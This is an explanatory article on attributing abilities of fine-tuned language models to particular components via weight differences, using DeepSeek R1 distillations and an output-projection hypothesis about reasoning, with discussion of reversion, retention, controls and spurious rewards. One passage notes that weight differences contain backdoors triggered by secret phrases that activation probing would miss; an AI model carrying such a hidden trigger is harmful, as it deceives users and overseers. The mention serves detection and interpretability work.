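# Attributing a Model's Abilities to Its Parts from Weight Differences Between Paired Models

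## What a weight difference is and what it is used to claim

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been trained. It adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. It normally leaves the network's structure unchanged, so anyone who has the weights from before and after can subtract one set from the other to see where they changed. Researchers use these differences to argue about which part of a network gave it a new ability. *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (Shao and Wu, 2025), for example, attributes the reasoning of language models mostly to a single type of matrix. The subtraction takes only a few lines of code, but showing that a part that changed is responsible for the ability is much harder, partly because "responsible" can mean several things.

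### The parts of a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding matrix maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a residual stream passing through the stack, which is the running sum of the token's embedding and the output of every layer so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another. After the last layer, an output head (lm_head in most code) converts the vector into a score for each possible next token.

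Each layer contains an attention block and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention block moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and it has several heads that do this in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the vector that reaches the block at token $i$. With $H$ heads, the block's output is

$$\text{attn}_i = W_O\begin{bmatrix} r_i^{1}\\ \vdots\\ r_i^{H}\end{bmatrix},\qquad r_i^{h}=\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}^{h}\,W_V^{h}x_j,\qquad A_{ij}^{h}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q^{h}x_i)\cdot(W_K^{h}x_j)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

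The query projection $W_Q$ and the key projection $W_K$ produce vectors of length $d$. The match between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key sets $A_{ij}$, the share of token $i$'s incoming information that comes from token $j$. The softmax makes these shares positive, and they add up to one. The value projection $W_V$ extracts the information to carry over from each token. The output projection $W_O$ (o_proj in code) maps the heads' combined output back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that $W_O$ splits into one block per head, so the attention layer's output is a sum over heads, $\sum_h W_O^h r_i^h$, where $r_i^h$ is head $h$'s output for token $i$ before the projection. One can therefore study a single head's part of $W_O$ as well as the whole matrix.

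The MLP works on each token separately:

$$\text{mlp}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left[\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\right]$$

Here the gate and up projections each map the vector to a longer one, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the down projection maps the product back to the stream's length.

Shao and Wu give the same two calculations in a more compact notation and list what such equations leave out: the addition back into the stream, the encoding of word order, the embeddings, the output head and the normalization. Normalization rescales the vector to a standard size before each block, then multiplies every entry by a trained number, its gain. The gains are a tiny fraction of the weights, but they scale everything that enters a block.

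The parts differ in size. In the Qwen2.5 models, which supply most of the base models in Shao and Wu's work, several query heads share one key head and one value head. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 40 query heads, 8 key heads and 8 value heads for the model with 32 billion parameters, so its key and value projections each have a fifth as many weights as its query or output projection. The report also shows that models with 7 billion or more parameters have separate matrices for the embedding and the output head, while those with up to 3 billion use one matrix for both, so a change to that matrix affects both ends of the network.

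Some papers use "output projection" to mean the output head, the map from the last vector to the vocabulary, rather than $W_O$. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) uses the term this way. So does *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for a tutoring metric, which located between 75% and 93% of the update's energy in "the output projection". A reader who took that to mean $W_O$ would look for the change in the wrong matrix. From here on, "output projection" means only $W_O$.

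### Subtracting one model from another

Paired models are two models with the same architecture, one of which started its further training from the other's weights. The base model is the member of the pair before that training, and the tuned model is the member after it. "Base" is relative: a model that has already learned to follow instructions is still the base model if the further training began there. For any one matrix, the weight difference is

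$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

and the same subtraction over every weight at once gives the difference for the whole network. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named the whole-network version a task vector. Adding it back to the base model gives exactly the tuned model. That is trivial as algebra, but it accounts for much of the method's appeal. If the two models run on the same input with the same code, whatever one does and the other doesn't must come from the difference, because nothing else distinguishes them.

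Ilharco and colleagues also showed that a weight difference can be used to change a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting weight difference from the original model's weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while the model's error on ordinary text barely rose. Using a random vector of the same magnitude instead left the share at 4.8%. This is good evidence that the difference as a whole carries the behaviour, but it doesn't indicate which part of the difference is responsible.

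Subtraction also needs no data. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B on Hugging Face in July 2025, and developers often publish such weights but not the training data. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, note that even public training sets are often too large to work through. The usual way to study a model is to feed it text and examine its activations, the vectors it computes internally, but this reveals only behaviour that the chosen text triggers. It will usually miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. The weight difference contains the backdoor whether or not anyone knows the phrase.

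Containing everything is not the same as showing it. Goel and colleagues say flatly that weight differences are not generally interpretable as they stand, and it's easy to see why when a 32-billion-parameter pair yields 32 billion numbers. There is a subtler difficulty too. If a matrix receives the same input $a$ in both models, its output shifts by $\Delta W a$, as Zhong and Raghunathan write it. But in the tuned model earlier layers have changed as well, so the input is now some other vector $a'$, and the full shift is

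$$W_{\text{tuned}}\,a' - W_{\text{base}}\,a = \Delta W\,a' + W_{\text{base}}\,(a' - a)$$

The second term can be large even where $\Delta W$ is zero, so a matrix that fine-tuning left unchanged may still do something new in the tuned model and may be essential to the new ability. If the changed part of a matrix does not act on the inputs that matter, the first term can be zero even where $\Delta W$ is large.

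### Five claims that are easy to run together

A component is any named part of the network, such as one type of matrix across all layers, one attention head, or a run of layers. Someone who concludes from a weight difference that a component is responsible for an ability might mean that the component changed during fine-tuning, that its change is necessary for the ability, that its change is sufficient, that it does more than other parts of equal size, or that we know how it produces the behaviour. Evidence for one of these claims can leave the others unsettled.

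Comparing the weights of two models shows which components changed and by how much, without any experiment on the models' behaviour. People sometimes also infer a component's function from the size of its change. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) compared two fine-tuning runs, one on training data with explanations and one on data without, and found the largest differences in the query projection and relatively minor ones in the output projection. The paper took this to suggest that explanations mainly affect how the model attends to relevant tokens. That may be true, but the size of a weight difference doesn't show what the change does.

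Necessity calls for an intervention. In the definition that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives, a component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when one removes the component. With paired models the thing to remove is the component's change, and the component itself stays in place with its old weights. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, call this reversion: start from the tuned model, set one component back to its base weights, and leave the rest tuned. The loss in performance is the necessity cost,

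$$\text{Nec}(C) = A(\text{tuned}) - A(\text{tuned, with } C \text{ reverted})$$

where $A$ is accuracy or some other score and $C$ is the component.

To test sufficiency, one turns the operation round. Retention keeps the component's tuned weights and sets everything else back to base. The share of the full gain that survives is the recovery,

$$\text{Rec}(C) = \frac{A(\text{only } C \text{ tuned}) - A(\text{base})}{A(\text{tuned}) - A(\text{base})}$$

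A recovery of 1 means that the component's change produces the whole improvement when the rest of the model keeps its base weights. The change is sufficient only relative to that base model, because the component does not solve the task alone.

A set of weight changes can be sufficient for most of an ability without being necessary for it. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned part of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognize 13 kinds of pattern in synthetic financial charts, and accuracy rose from 0.136 to 0.985. Restoring the original weights of the value and output projections together did not lower accuracy, yet keeping only the changes to those projections recovered 81% of the gain. Keeping only the MLP changes recovered 99%, and reverting them lowered accuracy by a little over one percentage point. A researcher who ran only the reversion test would have dismissed the value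 and output projections, while one who ran only the retention test might have concluded that the skill resides in them. More likely, both sets of changes support many of the same correct answers, so either can largely substitute for the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that an intervention that produces a behaviour shows neither that the component is necessary nor that it is the only one that could produce the behaviour.

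If keeping the tuned output projection recovers half the gain, it matters a great deal whether any other set of equally many weights would also recover half. A matched control runs the same test on another part of the network with the same number of weights. Liao and colleagues ran ten per setting, each a random selection of changed weights with the same count in every layer. In all five of their settings, the value and output projections recovered more of the improvement in loss (the error that training minimizes) than any of the ten controls. Matching the number of weights may not be enough. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which deals with tests that disable or replace components, calls for a control of the same kind in the same layer, since any component that matters for fluent text will affect a score that depends on fluent text.

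A component could pass every test of necessity, sufficiency and comparison without anyone knowing how it produces the behaviour. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) says of attention heads that necessity "does not identify what information the component carries or why the model needs it." For an output projection, an explanation would have to say which heads' blocks matter, what information they carry over from which tokens, and which later components use it.

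The wording of papers often blurs these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They attributed this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

### A component that changed and did nothing else

An invented case shows how far the first claim can be from the rest. Take a one-layer model in which the output projection and the down projection are both 2×2 matrices, and suppose that fine-tuning changed only these. The training data mixed sums with French sentences. In the vectors that reach either matrix, the first entry is nonzero only for sums and the second only for French. The weight differences are

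$$\Delta W_O = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 5\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix},\qquad \Delta W_{\text{down}} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

and accuracy on sums rose from 20% to 60%. By the usual measure of size, the square root of the summed squares, the output projection moved five times as far. Yet a sum arrives as $a = (1, 0)$, so $\Delta W_O\,a = (0, 0)$ while $\Delta W_{\text{down}}\,a = (1, 0)$.

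| Claim about the output projection and sums | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It changed | Size of the weight difference | 5, against 1 for the down projection |
| Its change is necessary | Revert it | Accuracy stays at 60% |
| Its change is sufficient | Retain only it | Accuracy stays at 20% |
| It does more than a part of equal size | Retain only the down projection | Accuracy is 60%, so it does less |
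| We know how it produces the gain | Trace its effect on sums | There is no effect to trace |

The large change reflects what the model learned about French, but a researcher trying to explain the arithmetic would have found it first.

### The hypothesis about reasoning

Shao and Wu, of Nanjing University, presented their paper at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. They compare base models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with tuned models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from them to reason at length. They assume that the weight difference "contains essential information" about the source of the new ability, and hypothesize that in a model that reasons well the output projection is "the single or at least the most important module" for reasoning. They offer four kinds of test, which they call stethoscopes. The first measures the weight difference of each component. The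 second merges the two models by copying one component of the tuned model into the base model. The third freezes most of a model and trains the output projection along with a few other parts. The fourth destroys components and checks whether the model can still hold a conversation. The hypothesis combines several of the five claims, since "most important" compares the output projection with other parts, while "single" implies that no other part would do. Shao and Wu leave open how the output projection would produce reasoning, and say that a theoretical understanding has still to be established.

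## Choosing the pair and finding out what else differs

The weight difference between two checkpoints of a model includes every change made between them, and fine-tuning rarely adds an ability without changing anything else. Before measuring anything, an investigator needs to confirm that the tuned model started from the base model's weights, then find out what else changed along with the ability.

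### Checking descent

The obvious place to look is the developer's documentation. DeepSeek's model card for R1, its large reasoning model, lists a base model for each of the six smaller models in the running case. DeepSeek made the smaller models by distillation, which here means supervised training on text generated by a stronger model, R1.

| Tuned model | Base model | Kind of starting point |
|---|---|---|
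| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Specialized in maths |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Specialized in maths |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | General |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | General |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | General |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Already instruction-tuned |

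Second-hand descriptions are less reliable. The chipmaker's page for the 8B model, NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*, describes it as built on the Llama3.1-8B-Instruct architecture, where DeepSeek names plain Llama-3.1-8B. Both Llama models have the same shape, so the subtraction runs without an error either way. But starting from the wrong one gives

$$W_{\text{R1}} - W_{\text{instruct}} = (W_{\text{R1}} - W_{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

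The result then includes the weight changes from a different model's instruction tuning, with their signs reversed. A component that Meta, Llama's developer, changed a lot could look as if DeepSeek had changed it.

The size of the weight difference can help show whether two models come from related training runs. If matrices $A$ and $B$ come from unrelated runs, their entries are close to uncorrelated, so the Frobenius norm of their difference is about $\sqrt{\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2}$. For matrices of similar norm, that is about 1.4 times the norm of either. After ordinary fine-tuning, the norm of the difference is usually a small fraction of the norm of either matrix.

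*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) made a finer comparison using singular values, the amounts by which a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. For each matrix, He and Cao ranked the singular values by size and divided one model's by the other's. Between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and either its instruction-tuned version or its R1 distillation, the ratio was nearly constant within each matrix, except among the smallest values. Between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have the same shape but different pretraining data, the ratios followed no regular pattern. Irregular ratios are therefore a reason to doubt that one model descends from the other. They don't prove that the two started separately, because a long second round of pretraining might also make the ratios irregular.

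### What changed along with the ability

Shao and Wu write that the weights are the "sole difference" between the two models in each pair. But DeepSeek writes in its model card: "We slightly change their configs and tokenizers." The tokenizer splits text into tokens, and its files usually include a chat template, which wraps the user's message in markers that show who is speaking. The configuration holds settings such as the maximum length of text the model accepts. If these files differ, the two models can receive different inputs when a user types the same question. Differences in behaviour come from the weights alone only if both models run with the same tokenizer, template and configuration.

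Small changes of this kind can affect a score. In *Update tokenizer_config.json*, robinxw, a user of the 7B distillation's public repository, pointed out that putting a tag into the template leaves the response without its opening tag. A scoring script that expects the tag could then misread a correct answer.

Templates can also make a base model look worse than it is. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with and without the official chat template. Accuracy was much lower with the template. When they then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, much of its apparent gain only brought it back to the accuracy it had without the template before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar complaint about the baselines in several papers on reasoning. They argue that training should at least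 beat what a few worked examples in the prompt achieve without any training.

Shao and Wu's merged models often produced nonsense through the software's "chat" interface but coherent answers through its plain "generate" interface, so they used "generate". They suspected that the models had processed the system prompt incorrectly. A cautious investigator would run both models in a pair under both templates and compare only scores from the same template.

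Training settings also differ between pairs. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the distillations used 800,000 samples, two to three passes over the data, batches of 64 and texts of up to 32,768 tokens. That is roughly 12,500 steps per pass, or 25,000 to 37,500 in total. The initial learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, ranged from 1e-4 for the 1.5B model to 2e-5 for the 70B model. A trend across model sizes may therefore reflect the fivefold difference in learning rate as well as the difference in size.

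The samples also reflected other effects of R1's training. DeepSeek had trained R1 not only to solve problems but also to keep to one language, write readably and give helpful and harmless answers, and long self-checking solutions had emerged from that training. On AIME 2024, a difficult American maths contest, Shao and Wu recorded an average of 2,421 tokens per answer from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 11,892 from its R1 distillation. Researchers often set different length limits for the two models. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) used limits of 3,072 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math and 8,192 for its R1 distillation, as well as different prompt templates. A component that mainly makes answers longer, or makes them end in the expected format, could easily be mistaken for one that improves the mathematics.

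### Six pairs and one recipe

Five of the six starting models had not gone through instruction tuning, so their weight differences reflect learning to answer a user as well as learning to reason. For the two maths models, some of the difference may also come from training on text about other subjects. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could already follow instructions, so its weight difference should reflect less of that learning. Shao and Wu still found the output projection's large change especially pronounced in the 70B pair. This supports their case a little, since it suggests that learning to follow instructions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

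The six pairs are not independent confirmations, though, because DeepSeek trained all six on text from the same teacher, with much the same recipe. For example, if very long training texts move the output projection further than other components, all six pairs would show a large change there, even if it had nothing to do with reasoning.

Shao and Wu also did not run all four of their tests on any single pair. They measured weight differences in the six R1 pairs, but their main merging result comes from the 1.5B pair. For the training test, they trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B and 32B on 1,000 reasoning examples, in batches of 16, for five passes. That is about 310 steps, or around 1% as many as in the R1 distillations. The destruction test used Qwen2.5-32B without a tuned counterpart. Evidence about the output projection from one of these set-ups may not apply to the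 others.

### Control pairs

One way to deal with so many simultaneous changes is to compare the pair of interest with another pair that shares most of them. He and Cao compared two descendants of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the instruction-tuned version and the R1 distillation. The singular values of the output projection had grown clearly more than those of other matrices in the distillation, but not in the instruction-tuned model. They found the same contrast in every reasoning model they studied.

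This is better evidence than the R1 pairs alone provide, because it makes it unlikely that every kind of fine-tuning changes the output projection this way. It doesn't isolate reasoning, since the two descendants also differ in their training data, the length of their answers and the developer's settings. He and Cao concluded from further experiments that the rotations are the important change and that the growth in singular values is a secondary effect, comparable to a temperature adjustment, so the growth may be distinctive of reasoning models without causing their reasoning.

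Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, assembled six matched sets from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families, each with a base, an instruction-tuned and a reasoning model. They measured how similar each layer's activations were to those in the rest of the model, then how far the layer's place in that pattern moved between the base model and the reasoning model, which they called displacement. In twelve comparisons within these sets, six with instruction-tuned models and six with reasoning models, displacement had almost no relation to how much a layer's weights had changed (median correlation −0.014).

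Some developers publish intermediate checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, which can also show when changes happened. Lee and colleagues followed layers 8 to 14 of OLMo 3 7B through its supervised reasoning training. Displacement appeared in layers 12 and 13 within the first 1,000 steps and in layers 8 to 11 only later. By step 12,000 the pattern was 97% of the way to its final form, yet accuracy on AIME rose another 13 to 18 percentage points after that. Someone with only the first and last checkpoints might have attributed the entire gain to the changes in those layers.

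Correlations across checkpoints can mislead, because nearly everything grows during training and so correlates with everything else. The development of the pattern in layers 8 to 14 had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on AIME 2025, but this is less impressive given that another block of seven layers reached 0.92. Lee and colleagues compared layers 8 to 14 with 13 other blocks and found that they had the highest correlation on all three benchmarks. They also found that copying these layers from intermediate checkpoints into the base model improved its accuracy.

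Public pairs normally come from one training run each. Investigators who train their own pair can repeat the run with several random seeds, which vary things like the order of the data, and see whether the same components change each time. They can also train the same base model for the same number of steps on data unrelated to the ability. If a component changes just as much in that run, the size of its change is not evidence that it contributes to the ability.

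### Training on rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, came close to running that last control, although they were studying training methods rather than weight differences. (Rulin Shao, the first author, is not the Shao of the running case.) They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. They kept the model, the problems and the algorithm the same, and replaced the check with something worse. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

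| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The commonest of the untrained model's 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Some of the figures changed between versions. The summary that Chandak and colleagues quote gives 16.4 for the boxed answers and 24.6 for the wrong ones. The two figures that matter most, 21.4 for random rewards and 29.1 for correct ones, are unchanged in Shao and colleagues' February 2026 revision.

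They trained ten models. Rewarding wrong answers also helped general Qwen2.5 models, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse under spurious rewards. The benefit shrank on newer problems. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all ten models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

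Shao and colleagues think a random reward mostly brings out a habit the model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, without being able to run it, and was right far more often when it wrote code. Under spurious rewards, that share rose above 90%. Making the untrained model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4%. They attributed the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much one update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise by 10 percentage points but a token at 1% by only 0.2, so tokens the model already favours can gain more probability.

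Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved with clipping switched off. Shao and colleagues had also seen some unclipped runs improve, but attributed this to chance because results without clipping varied greatly from seed to seed. A handful of runs can't settle the question when results vary this much.

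Chen and colleagues argue that the strength of the model matters more. Suppose it writes $G$ answers to a problem and $n_c$ are correct. Correct rewards would favour the correct answers by a total of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. Random rewards reduce this by an amount $\Delta$, with

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

With 16 answers, the variance is 1 when half are correct and about 0.44 when 14 are, which fits their observation that strong models train more smoothly. The lower variance doesn't explain why those models improve, because on average everything that correct rewards would have contributed is lost, however strong the model is.

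Their experiments are more informative than the formula. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the tuned model in the running case's 8B pair, went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before that unclipped run collapsed, so the effect isn't confined to Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model, though only on two kinds of logic puzzle. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of the training answers wrong, but did worse on graph problems once half were wrong. How well a model suits the task seems to matter more than which family it belongs to.

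Wu and colleagues offer another explanation, that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, it completed none. When they repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Chen and colleagues reply that contamination can't explain their Llama result, but they also describe that model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500, so it is a weak counterexample. Their stronger counterexample is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was probably contaminated too but gained much less from the same training.

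In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards by copying activations from the tuned model into the base model at chosen layers. Copying MLP activations recovered more of the accuracy than copying those of attention heads. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of memorized answers, and found no comparable pattern in Llama. Their conclusion rests partly on the assumption that the model had memorized every question that went from wrong to right. The absence of signs of recall on LiveMathBench gives this assumption some support. If they are right, a researcher searching this pair for the source of improved reasoning would have found the mechanism for recalling memorized answers instead.

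*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, regards the cause as still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Whichever explanation is right, up to 21 of the 29 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500 required no information about which answers were correct. A component that accounts for such a gain might make the model prefer Python or help it recall a stored solution. The summary of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 ICML conference recommends testing several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. A weight-difference study could do the same, and check whether a component changes as much under random rewards as under correct ones.

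R1 distillation is supervised training on worked solutions, so these experiments don't show that the gains in the running example are illusory. But they do make it risky to generalize from Qwen2.5 to other language models. Shao and Wu include two Llama pairs when they measure weight differences, but they merge, train and destroy components only in Qwen2.5 models.

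## Measuring how far each component moved

Once a pair of models is chosen, the next step is to measure each component's weight difference and see which is largest. Different measures can rank the same components differently because a matrix can change in several ways.

### Distance between the weights

The commonest measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the summed squares of the entries:

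$$\|\Delta W\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(\Delta W_{ij})^2}$$

It is the straight-line distance between the two matrices if one treats every weight as a coordinate. Since a bigger matrix has more entries to add up, researchers often divide by something. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns,

$$\text{RMS change}=\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\sqrt{mn}},\qquad \text{relative change}=\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W_{\text{base}}\|_F}$$

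The root-mean-square (RMS) change measures how far a typical weight moved, and the relative change measures how far the matrix moved compared with its size. Some papers instead report each component's share of the total squared norm of the change. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) does this for a model that combines attention with Mamba layers, which also carry information between tokens. The Mamba input projections accounted for 52% of this total, the shared experts (a kind of MLP) for 43% and attention for 6%. Because the norm is squared, a component that moved twice as far as another gets four times the share.

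A norm can't distinguish a few weights that moved far from many that moved slightly. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured relative change over whole models and got about 0.0014 after reinforcement learning, against 0.0035 and 0.0094 after supervised fine-tuning. It took these figures as support for the idea that reinforcement learning makes sparse, targeted changes, but they show only that the total change was small.

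A histogram of the ratio $\Delta W_{ij}/W_{\text{base},ij}$ for each weight shows how the change is distributed. A ratio of 0.4 means that the weight grew by 40%, and a ratio below −1 means that it changed sign. But a tiny change to a weight near zero can produce an enormous ratio. *PRISM* (2026) avoids this by counting only how many weights changed by more than 1%.

None of these measures shows whether two training runs changed a component in the same way. For that, one can take the cosine similarity of the two differences, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated:

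$$\cos(\Delta W_1,\Delta W_2)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}(\Delta W_1)_{ij}(\Delta W_2)_{ij}}{\|\Delta W_1\|_F\,\|\Delta W_2\|_F}$$

*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess-playing language models, compared two reinforcement learning runs that started from different checkpoints. The average similarity between their weight changes was 0.05 in the first 27 layers and about −0.01 in the last 13. So even when two runs move a component equally far, their changes may be almost unrelated.

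### Singular values, rank and rotation

Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

The right singular vectors $v_k$ are perpendicular input directions, and the left singular vectors $u_k$ are perpendicular output directions. An input along $v_k$ comes out along $u_k$, stretched by the singular value $\sigma_k$. Comparing the decompositions of the base and tuned matrices separates two kinds of change:

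$$\text{growth}_k=\frac{\sigma_k^{\text{tuned}}}{\sigma_k^{\text{base}}},\qquad \theta_k=\arccos\left|u_k^{\text{base}}\cdot u_k^{\text{tuned}}\right|$$

Growth shows whether the matrix amplifies its input more than before. The angle $\theta_k$ measures how far an output direction rotated, and the same formula with $v_k$ gives the rotation of an input direction. The formula takes an absolute value because a singular vector's sign is arbitrary.

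One can also compute the singular values of $\Delta W$, which show how many independent directions the change is spread over. The rank of $\Delta W$ is the number of nonzero singular values. After ordinary training nearly all of them are nonzero, so it's more useful to measure how many one must keep to preserve the tuned model's behaviour.

Vu, in *Does reasoning exists in low rank*, tried this with DeepScaleR-1.5B, which other developers had trained from the 1.5B R1 distillation by reinforcement learning. The largest singular value of the difference between the two models was about 0.12. Between the distillation and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it was about 5, and the values fell off much more slowly. Vu then kept only the 64 largest directions of each matrix's reinforcement learning difference and copied the embeddings, output head and normalization in full. On AIME 2024, with a majority vote over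 32 answers, the reduced model scored 61.3%, against 59.0% for DeepScaleR and 54.7% for the distillation. The 2.3-point improvement over DeepScaleR is less than one of the contest's 30 problems, but the discarded directions evidently contributed little.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning concentrates its changes in few directions, and that supervised fine-tuning and distillation produce differences 10 to 100 times larger than reinforcement learning does. The differences in the six R1 pairs are therefore large and spread out, so there is more change to sort through.

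### Change in output on real inputs

All the measures so far come from the weights alone. To find out how much a change matters in use, one can record the vectors $a$ that reach the matrix while the model reads real text, and compute

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W\,a\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|W_{\text{base}}\,a\|^2}}$$

If the inputs were spread evenly over all directions, $D$ would equal the relative change. Real activations are heavily concentrated in some directions, so $D$ and the relative change can differ greatly.

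$D$ holds the input fixed, so it leaves out the effect of changes in earlier layers. To include them, one can run both complete models and compare their activations, commonly with centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry, ignoring uniform scaling and rotation. The two approaches can disagree badly. In the matched sets that Lee and colleagues assembled, a layer's weight change had almost no relation to its displacement.

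### One matrix, changed in two ways

Suppose that a base matrix could end up as either of two tuned matrices:

$$W_{\text{base}}=\begin{bmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{rotated}}=\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{scaled}}=\begin{bmatrix}4.2&1.4\\1.4&4.2\end{bmatrix}$$

The base matrix has singular values 4 and 2, along the diagonal directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The rotated matrix has the same singular values, but along the axes. The scaled matrix is 1.4 times the base matrix.

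| Measure | Rotated | Scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of the difference | 2.00 | 1.79 |
| RMS change per weight | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Relative change | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Ratio per weight | 0.33, −1, −1, −0.33 | 0.4 for all four |
| Growth of singular values | 1, 1 | 1.4, 1.4 |
| Singular values of the difference | 1.41, 1.41 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Rotation | 45° | 0° |
| Relative change in output for input (1, 1) | 0.35 | 0.40 |
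| Relative change in output for input (1, −1) | 0.71 | 0.40 |

The two changes are about the same size by any measure of distance, but rotating the matrix changes the direction of its outputs, while scaling it only makes them larger. This difference matters for the output projection.

### The output projection in the R1 pairs

For their first test, Shao and Wu computed the Frobenius norm of the weight difference for each of the seven attention and MLP matrices in every layer of each pair. In the 1.5B pair, the output projection changed most among the attention matrices and second most overall. In the other five pairs it changed most overall, and at 14B and 32B the norm of its difference was at least twice that of any other component. Because the MLP matrices have more weights, the gap between them and the output projection was even larger per weight.

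Shao and Wu also plotted the ratio for each weight. The plots had a single peak around zero for six of the seven types of matrix, but two peaks for the output projection. They thought it reasonable to guess from this that the output projection plays a pivotal role, though they said the pattern might be a coincidence.

For four of the same pairs, He and Cao measured how much the singular values grew. The table gives the average growth over all layers for the largest 90% of the values.

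| Base model | Output projection, R1 distillation | Value projection, R1 distillation | Output projection, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.355 | 0.951 | 0.904 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.380 | 0.974 | 0.906 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.411 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
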